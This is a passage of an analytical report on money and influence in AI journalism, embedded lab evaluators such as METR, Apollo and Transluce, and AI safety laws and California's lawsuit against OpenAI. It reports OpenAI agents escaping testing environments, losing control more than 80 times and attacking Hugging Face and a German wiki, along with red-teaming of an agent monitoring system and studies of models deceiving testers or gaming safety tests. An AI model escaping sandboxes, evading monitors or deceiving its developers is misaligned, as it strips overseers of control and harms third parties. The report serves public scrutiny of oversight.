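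Grants are generally poorly suited to slow investigations. Farrow and Marantz spent a year and a half on Sam Altman, twice as long as a Tarbell placement. A fellow who starts in September and leaves in May could find a promising source in March and have to hand that source over to a stranger. Tarbell allows some placements to run for a second year, and training a young reporter may bring benefits long after the fellowship ends. But a newsroom also needs experienced editors, lawyers and enough money to survive a lawsuit, and few donors offer to pay for these after the first grant runs out.

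Employers may also come to rely on donors' money. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. There is no evidence that one caused the other, but a manager who has to cut salaries has a reason to spare a reporter who costs nothing. Sixteen fellows are a large addition to such a small field, and most of the money that supports them comes from one foundation in California, which could withdraw it.

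### A donor with shares in Anthropic

A donor can also have a financial stake in a lab. The Omidyar Network, the charitable organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, gives independent journalists six-month residencies. The terms in *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* were $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all, with full editorial independence. One resident was the technology writer Jasmine Sun. The network had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares were worth more than $55 million when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026.

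*The New York Times* announced on 17 November that it had hired Sun as a contributing opinion writer. The next day, as Anthropic priced its shares, it published her essay on what the company's employees believe about safety and whether Anthropic could keep to its mission after listing. ifeng reports that the essay did not mention the residency. Omidyar Network said its residents had complete editorial autonomy. Sun had also received a Tarbell grant, but Crosson said it funded a different article, about data centres, which disclosed the grant.

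ZeroHedge, which first made the complaint, often writes to provoke, and ifeng notes that there is no direct evidence of any investor interfering with the essay. The residency is public, though, and readers of an essay about Anthropic published the day the company priced its shares would probably have wanted to know about it. The *Times* could easily have disclosed it in a sentence.

### Money from the labs

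The opposite worry is that labs can buy gentler coverage, and they have much more money than Tarbell. Licensing deals typically cover a publisher's current articles, its archive or both. Brookings' *Can journalism survive AI?* (2024) found that early deals mostly ran for about two years and often gave newsrooms access to the lab's tools. It also found that small, local and investigative outlets were largely missing out on these deals, so the money tends to go to the publishers that need it least.

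News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, has a deal with OpenAI worth up to $250 million over five years, according to The Contrarian. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, *Bild* and Business Insider, agreed to one worth about $13 million a year for three years. The Associated Press, *The Atlantic*, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, *People* and Vox have also signed deals, mostly on undisclosed terms. The Contrarian argues that these deals are making newsrooms financially dependent on the industry they cover.

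"Depend" is too strong a word for News Corp, since $50 million a year is about 0.6% of its revenue of more than $8 billion. But the money costs almost nothing to earn, because the company has already paid for the articles, and executives would notice if it stopped. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, treats his company's OpenAI deal as an ordinary sale. "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes," he told the Columbia Journalism Review. Issie Lapowsky, the journalist who interviewed him, was in the same group of Omidyar residents as Sun. The field is so small that it is difficult to find someone to write about the money who has no connection to any of it.

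AI labs also give to journalism. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million, half in cash and half in product credits, to the Lenfest Institute's programme for AI in newsrooms, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). Two months earlier it had renewed its support for nonprofit local news with more than $5 million, according to the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026). Together these gifts exceed Tarbell's $10 million pledge, but they pay for different work. In the first round of Lenfest grants, *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to help sell advertising, and *The Minnesota Star Tribune* planned to experiment with summaries, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024).

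Ben Werdmuller hired two fellows through the Lenfest programme when he was a technology director at ProPublica, an investigative nonprofit. *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026) recalls that he didn't feel he had to give up the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. He no longer works there and calls himself far from an AI fan, which makes him more believable than a current grantee. But he ran technology and didn't edit stories about OpenAI. A newsroom that has built its work around a lab's products may find it awkward to stop using them, even if the lab never mentions the newsroom's coverage.

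### OpenAI's talk show and the *Washington Post*'s editorials

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a media company that broadcasts a three-hour live talk show about technology every weekday. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (Simo, 2026), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She also said that TBPN would be part of OpenAI's strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, and that the hosts would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show.

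TBPN had expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple it in 2026, but OpenAI planned to wind down the show's advertising business, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. The show would then depend on one owner for money instead of many advertisers. The hosts can say what they like on air, and one stressed that nobody has to approve it first, but they work for the company they most often need to discuss.

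OpenAI's purchase of TBPN probably didn't reduce public scrutiny of AI labs much, because the show did little investigating before. Its hosts came from start-ups, and they celebrate company funding rounds by banging a gong. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) puts the show's following at about 345,000 on X and 74,000 on YouTube, including many founders, investors and executives. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, said in that report that the purchase could backfire if viewers came to see the show as a company mouthpiece. The industry insiders OpenAI wanted to reach are the people most likely to notice a change of tone.

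Jeff Bezos's ownership of *The Washington Post* raises a similar problem at a newspaper that does investigate. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) describes reporting that the *Post* had published editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of building more data centres, often without clearly mentioning that Bezos is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which runs many of them. Editorials traditionally express an owner's opinions, so this isn't evidence that Bezos has interfered with the *Post*'s reporters. But local objections to data centres are a live political dispute, and readers who don't know about Bezos's interest can't take it into account when they judge the *Post*'s arguments.

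### Whether payment changes coverage

Research on advertisers gives good reason to worry that funders influence coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen, examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Recalls make a good test because readers want to know about defects that manufacturers would rather not publicize. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition for readers reduced this bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising made it worse.

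Advertising doesn't influence coverage at every publication. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), by Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, found that three personal finance magazines favoured funds from companies that had advertised with them when recommending investments, but it found no such link at two national newspapers. A specialist magazine depends on a few advertisers in one industry, so losing one would hurt it more than it would hurt a national newspaper.

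If AI coverage works the same way, the risk should be greatest at small technology publications and at outlets short of money. It should be lower for a scoop about OpenAI, because a source whose story one newspaper ignores can take it to another. An advertiser can stop paying next week, but a lab with a multi-year licence may have to keep paying regardless of what the publisher prints. The lab's influence is greatest when the contract comes up for renewal. Axel Springer signed in December 2023, so its original three-year term ends in about December 2026. The months around that date would be a good time to compare Politico's coverage of OpenAI with coverage by rival publications.

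Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI coverage by outlets with and without deals. Comparing simple averages would show little about the deals' effect, since publishers that already like AI may be more willing to sign. A better study would look at events that every outlet could have covered, such as a lawsuit or a safety failure, and measure whether each outlet's coverage changed after its deal, compared with outlets that never signed. It would measure prominence as well as tone, because the newspapers in the recall study favoured their advertisers mostly by writing less.

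Individual stories at least show that a deal with an AI company does not buy an outlet's silence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Altman's private investments two years after News Corp signed with OpenAI. Axios had an OpenAI deal when it published employees' fears about unreleased models. Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*, signed with OpenAI in August 2024, and the magazine still ran Farrow and Marantz's investigation. Reuters agreed in October 2024 to supply news to Meta's chatbot, and ten months later it published Horwitz's story exposing the chatbot's rules. Vox Media announced its deal with OpenAI a week after Piper's second story on the exit agreements, so it was presumably negotiating while she was reporting.

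Editors would find major exclusives like these very hard to turn down. Payment is more likely to affect doubtful cases, such as a tip that needs three months of checking and may come to nothing, and outsiders would never hear about those.

### Which safeguards answer which objection

News organisations have several ways to protect reporters from the people who pay, but each deals with a fairly narrow problem.

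| Objection | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Readers don't know who paid | A note in the story from its first version | Readers still can't tell whether the money mattered |
| A payer could order, change or stop a story | A firewall that leaves every editorial decision to the newsroom | Reporters may guess what would please the payer |
| A payer decides which subjects get reporters | General grants that aren't tied to a topic | Donors who care about one topic may give less |
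| One donor could end the work by leaving | A pooled fund, in which many donors' money goes through one body | Readers may find it harder to trace the money |
| A publisher is suing a lab or selling to it | Separate business and news staff, and a note in stories about that lab | The owner still gains or loses |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, and it would have prevented most of the embarrassment at NBC and the *Times*. Brookings ends its commentary on AI and journalism, which sharply criticizes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, by disclosing that all four donate to the institution, so readers can judge the article with that in mind. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. NBC's late note suggests that newsrooms also need to check who funds Tarbell when they disclose that support.

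A firewall is meant to stop donors from interfering in reporting, but it doesn't stop them from influencing the choice of subject. Proof News, a small nonprofit newsroom, says on its *Donors* page that it follows a common standard of separating coverage decisions from all sources of revenue. Tarbell says it has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. Still, newsrooms that apply for Tarbell's grants know that its list of priorities includes lobbying by AI companies and doesn't include local water pollution. This is legitimate, and most specialist funding works this way, but it means that donors help choose what gets investigated, even if they never see the reporting before publication.

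Pooled funds make it harder for any one donor to exert pressure, but they also make donations less transparent. Future of Media Project's *Index of Emerging Nonprofit Media and Donors* (2021) noted that NewsMatch, a programme that raises money for nonprofit newsrooms, runs through a charity whose donors are harder to track. Tarbell passes on money from 11 funders, but 89% of it comes from one, Coefficient Giving, so it is barely a pooled fund. In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 raised through the fundraising site Manifund because the site had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. That was about 0.1% of Tarbell's recorded income, whereas refusing Coefficient Giving's money would mean closing most of its programmes.

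## Whether auditors with inside access can replace reporters

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, relies on donations much as Tarbell does, but it can get closer to AI labs than any reporter can. By October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR staff company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. If outsiders like these can lawfully read a lab's records and understand them, the public may depend less on unhappy employees willing to call a newspaper.

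Most of these outsiders, including METR, are external evaluators. Few are auditors in the strict sense yet, since an audit checks a company against a stated standard. The contract a lab offers largely determines how far either group could replace reporters.

### What evaluators can find from inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside a company long before the public can use it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. An evaluator can't inspect those procedures by testing the finished model.

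Evaluators can also find problems that nobody at the lab knows about. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. A reporter could have learned of those weaknesses only if somebody inside had already noticed them and was willing to talk.

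The other advantage is that evaluators can come back. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on risk five times. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that one of the reports did not adequately support its conclusion. That report dealt with the danger that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was used, but METR thought the survey showed very little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

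By the autumn METR had much better evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

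METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Mills's sources at Axios could report that staff were frightened, but they gave readers no claim this precise to dispute.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the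 company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between the two versions is small, and Anthropic's public wording was defensible. Still, the gap is evidence of what a lab's managers believed when they made a public statement. Outsiders normally get such evidence only from a leak or a court case, but here nobody had to risk their job to find it.

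### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It has therefore given METR "employee-like" access, so that evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

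METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture as examples. METR may tell the public that Anthropic has redacted something and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower publishing rights.

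Anthropic doesn't pay METR. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies for funding. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has ample funding even if it displeases a lab.

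Anthropic had broader rights over the first major publications than the October announcement suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company could redact any non-public information. METR began the assessment two months before the announcement, so an older agreement may explain the difference. METR freely shared its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

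Even under those terms, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's terms

On 12 September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic by bringing in evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

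Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it won't have employee-like access. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December checking whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. The table compares these terms with the ones Anthropic announced for METR.

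| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | METR, across risks, incidents and practices | Both agreed in advance to examine OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Who pays | METR's donors, with free use of models from Anthropic | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI |
| Who controls access | Anthropic, which could withdraw it | OpenAI, which approves the staff and any request for more |
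| What the evaluator may publish | Its own assessments, after redactions in set categories | Results on released models only, after redactions of non-public information |

Transluce will study an internal model but can't publish results about it. Outsiders know least about internal models, which are also the ones that worried Mills's sources. If Transluce found that an internal model regularly deceived its testers, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that will receive the unredacted findings. The public would have to wait until OpenAI released the model to learn of the deception, and might never learn of it if OpenAI didn't release the model.

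Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could spot it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unflattering.

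As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Larkfield had a similar agreement, and an engineer told the evaluator that the chief executive had read the memo about the cancelled hotel bookings before the launch. If the evaluator couldn't find the email, it would have to ask Larkfield to confirm the most damaging fact in the case. If Larkfield refused, the evaluator could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. A reporter who heard the same thing from the engineer and one colleague could print it.

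METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose it. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, though auditors don't normally receive such offers from the companies they examine.

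OpenAI may also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a security hole that OpenAI needs to close. But if the evaluator finds that a model isn't ready for release, a delay could let OpenAI launch it before anyone outside reads the report.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, a dispute about access reached the press. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at the organisation Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, a vague final report might have seemed reassuring.

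### Six days with the Hugging Face logs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. This is the best test so far of whether outsiders can investigate a real incident. The investigators had only six days. They worked on laptops that OpenAI supplied and read thousands of logs of what the agents did.

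Reporters could hardly have done this. They might have obtained a few logs from a source, but would have struggled to tell whether the logs were typical. Few could have interpreted a model's reasoning confidently. The outside investigators also gave the public an account of the agents that did not come from OpenAI's press office.

METR called the result a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Critics said the investigators had too little time and too little access. Even 3,000 logs in six days would mean 500 a day, which leaves little time to follow up anything odd. The larger limitation was that the investigation focused on the agents. Their logs can show what they did and often how they reasoned about it, but are unlikely to show what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand or why they accepted the risk. To find that out, the investigators would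 have needed the managers' messages, interviews with them, and probably months.

METR seems to have seen the problem. On 28 July it published proposals on which questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, what access that might require and how investigators should share their findings. In September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about the incident and similar risks across the industry. Apollo argued that testing finished models could not have prevented the breach because the problem behind it arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore need to be inside a lab before anything goes wrong.

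Having evaluators in place before an incident would help, but it wouldn't settle who decides what they investigate afterward. A lab that opens its logs for six days but withholds its managers' emails is choosing which parts of the incident outsiders can describe.

### Who can send the evaluators home

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't truly independent and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last point is the most serious. It undermines Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, since a bank can't ask the regulator's staff to leave because it dislikes their report.

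Gyges's evidence about independence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. AI safety is a small field, so the people best able to evaluate a lab have often been colleagues, friends or housemates of the people who work there. These ties may make an evaluator too ready to accept a friend's explanation, though they don't make outright dishonesty more likely.

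METR has so far been willing to contradict Anthropic, but it has done so while judging the danger from the company's models to be low, and while Anthropic was eager to show that it welcomed scrutiny. Nobody knows how the relationship would hold up if METR concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to release. Although METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, it needs the company's permission to do the work that makes it unusual.

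Politicians have tried two ways to make outside checks depend less on the labs' goodwill. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading labs signed in September 2026. As Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord isn't legally binding, and that wording is loose enough to cover both METR's access at Anthropic and a six-week pilot with restrictions on publication. OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise.

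Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. For the labs it covers, the law fixes the worst weakness of a voluntary arrangement, which is that a lab can choose to have no auditor.

An auditor with a legal duty can still depend on its client for income. Companies normally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and in Dyck and colleagues' study, auditors who exposed fraud often lost the client. If Larkfield paid an auditor $5 million a year and could hire a different one next time, the auditor would risk losing that income by reporting that Larkfield had knowingly launched a faulty model. METR avoids this by refusing to take money from labs, but charity probably couldn't pay for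 every lab's annual audit indefinitely. Labs could instead fund the audits through a levy, with a public body choosing the auditors.

The labs accept parts of this argument. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

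### What auditors would check against

A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no similar rules exist for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine its developers, and a model that scores well on tests of good behaviour may only have learned to pass them. She thinks people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" labs as if the science were further along than it is.

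If she is right, a clean audit could mislead people. An auditor might truthfully confirm that a lab had run every test in its safety policy, and readers might conclude that the model was safe, though the audit had shown only that the lab followed its policy on testing.

Some groups are trying to write the missing rules. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing of AI labs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on which he is lead author, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time checking particular systems and rely on much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers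 and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If an audit's level were published, readers would at least know how much the auditor had taken on trust.

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a more modest standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI, and will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

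### Whether confidentiality is a fair price

Defenders of these arrangements reply that a lab would never let anyone in if it expected to see its training methods in a newspaper, and the public would then learn less. The labs' fear of leaks is also reasonable. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and systematically probed METR's infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a group that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is also somewhat persuasive for anyone who worries about AI, because publishing a lab's best methods could help its rivals build dangerous models sooner.

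This reply works well for architecture details and customer data, which the public can do without, but less well for evidence that is open to interpretation. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Other experts might have read it differently, but they haven't seen it. Cotra worries most that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators.

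It also doesn't justify every restriction. OpenAI could redact its secrets from Transluce's report, as it can for released models, instead of forbidding all results about internal ones. Reporting that an internal model deceived its testers in 12% of trials would help a competitor very little.

Reporters can publish without the lab's consent, but they often can't show readers their evidence either, because it might identify a source. A reader of Mills's story has to trust her judgement, much as a reader of METR's report has to trust METR's. METR can at least list the kinds of evidence it is holding back, and a reporter could use that list to decide where to start asking questions.

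### Whether an audit would have found the exit agreements

What auditors can uncover depends heavily on their brief. None of the four assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November would have uncovered its exit agreements, because the assessors are assigned to study models, monitoring and safety tests. Apollo, for example, could spend its four months reading training data and have no reason to look at personnel files.

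A broader audit of how the company is run, of the kind Brundage and colleagues want, might have done better. An auditor who asked for the standard departure papers would have found the clauses quickly. But before May 2024, few people outside OpenAI would have considered the wording of exit contracts an AI safety risk, so an auditor might not have thought to ask. An auditor working from the company's own safety policy would probably have skipped the contracts.

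Interviews with staff might not have helped either. The people who knew most about the agreements had already left, and OpenAI would have had to release them from the terms before they could speak freely to an auditor. Piper's sources took a legal risk by showing her their documents, and she didn't need anyone's approval to widen her inquiry.

If an auditor had found the clauses anyway, privilege probably wouldn't have covered the contracts, since OpenAI had sent them to the people leaving, but it might well have covered the company's lawyers' advice about them. Under terms like Transluce's, the unredacted findings would go to a board committee, and OpenAI could ask to remove non-public information from the public version. The committee might have deleted the clauses and released the former staff from them. That would have been good for the staff, but it could have happened without the public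 learning that Altman had signed papers containing the powers he said he hadn't known about.

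## Whether regulators, courts and investors can compel disclosure

Terms like those would have let OpenAI decide how much of an auditor's findings the public could read. A court or a state attorney general can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, without a lab's agreement, and a witness who lies under oath risks prison. Reporters can't compel a lab to answer, and a spokesman who misleads them usually breaks no law.

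The law can also reach labs that reporters have mostly left alone, such as Google DeepMind and xAI. A legal duty to report accidents applies regardless of how a lab's staff feel about their employer.

So far, though, governments have used this power mostly to inform themselves. When officials have gone further, someone outside government had usually noticed the problem first.

### What three laws require

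California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Labs can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which fills in much of the detail. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises California's rules on incidents, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main terms of New York's law.

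| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework | A summary of training data and, under the code, shortened safety documents where these help to assess or reduce a risk |
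| What goes only to the authority | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal models | Incident reports | Incident reports and the full safety documents |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

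The penalties differ greatly in size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in enough revenue to cover California's maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes, while a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and most of the trouble that AI agents caused in 2026 injured nobody. Larkfield would not have had to report its cancelled hotel bookings on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion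 in damage.

SB 53 has stronger rules against dishonesty. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids the largest developers to mislead anyone about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments the state can enforce. But each lab writes its own framework, so a cautious lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

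### What officials learn and the public doesn't

A lab can meet its duty to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services without telling its customers. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from its Public Records Act, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. A reporter therefore has no right to see an incident report the office holds. The office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

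Other public-records laws also have gaps. New York's lets agencies withhold trade secrets. Anyone in the European Union can ask the Commission for documents, but it may withhold them to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation.

In the German wiki incident, this secrecy hid when OpenAI reported to the Commission. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on a Saturday in September 2026 that its agents had taken over the site. Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* reports that the Commission announced the following Monday that it had received a formal incident report from the company, but did not say when. If OpenAI filed the report in August, European officials knew about the incident before the public did. If it filed that weekend, outside researchers had reported the incident first. Without the filing date, the public can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue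 delay".

There are some good reasons for confidentiality, but they support delaying and redacting reports rather than keeping them secret permanently. An early report may describe a security hole that nobody has closed yet, and a lab that expects a newspaper to publish its report may have its lawyers write it. Air accident investigators keep some evidence confidential, such as cockpit recordings, and still publish their conclusions.

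Labs can also go to court to challenge a duty to publish. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to reveal what data they trained on. It called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Legislators can avoid much of this conflict by requiring confidential filing instead, but the public then learns less.

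### California against OpenAI

The fullest test so far of whether a government can compel an AI lab to disclose information began with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

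Bonta's investigation seems to have produced one important new fact. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had already said that it had warned more than 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, but the number of separate failures is more revealing. The public learned that number because Bonta chose to put it in a lawsuit. An official who had received it in a confidential report might not have made it public.

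Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. These claims concern what managers knew, and no court has tested them yet.

Bonta's complaint also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigations. If he is right, a rich company can delay answering a subpoena for weeks or months, and the state then has to ask a judge for help.

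The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If it instead counted each customer the company had misled about safety, the total could run into billions. Bonta also wants an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models and may matter more to the company than the penalty.

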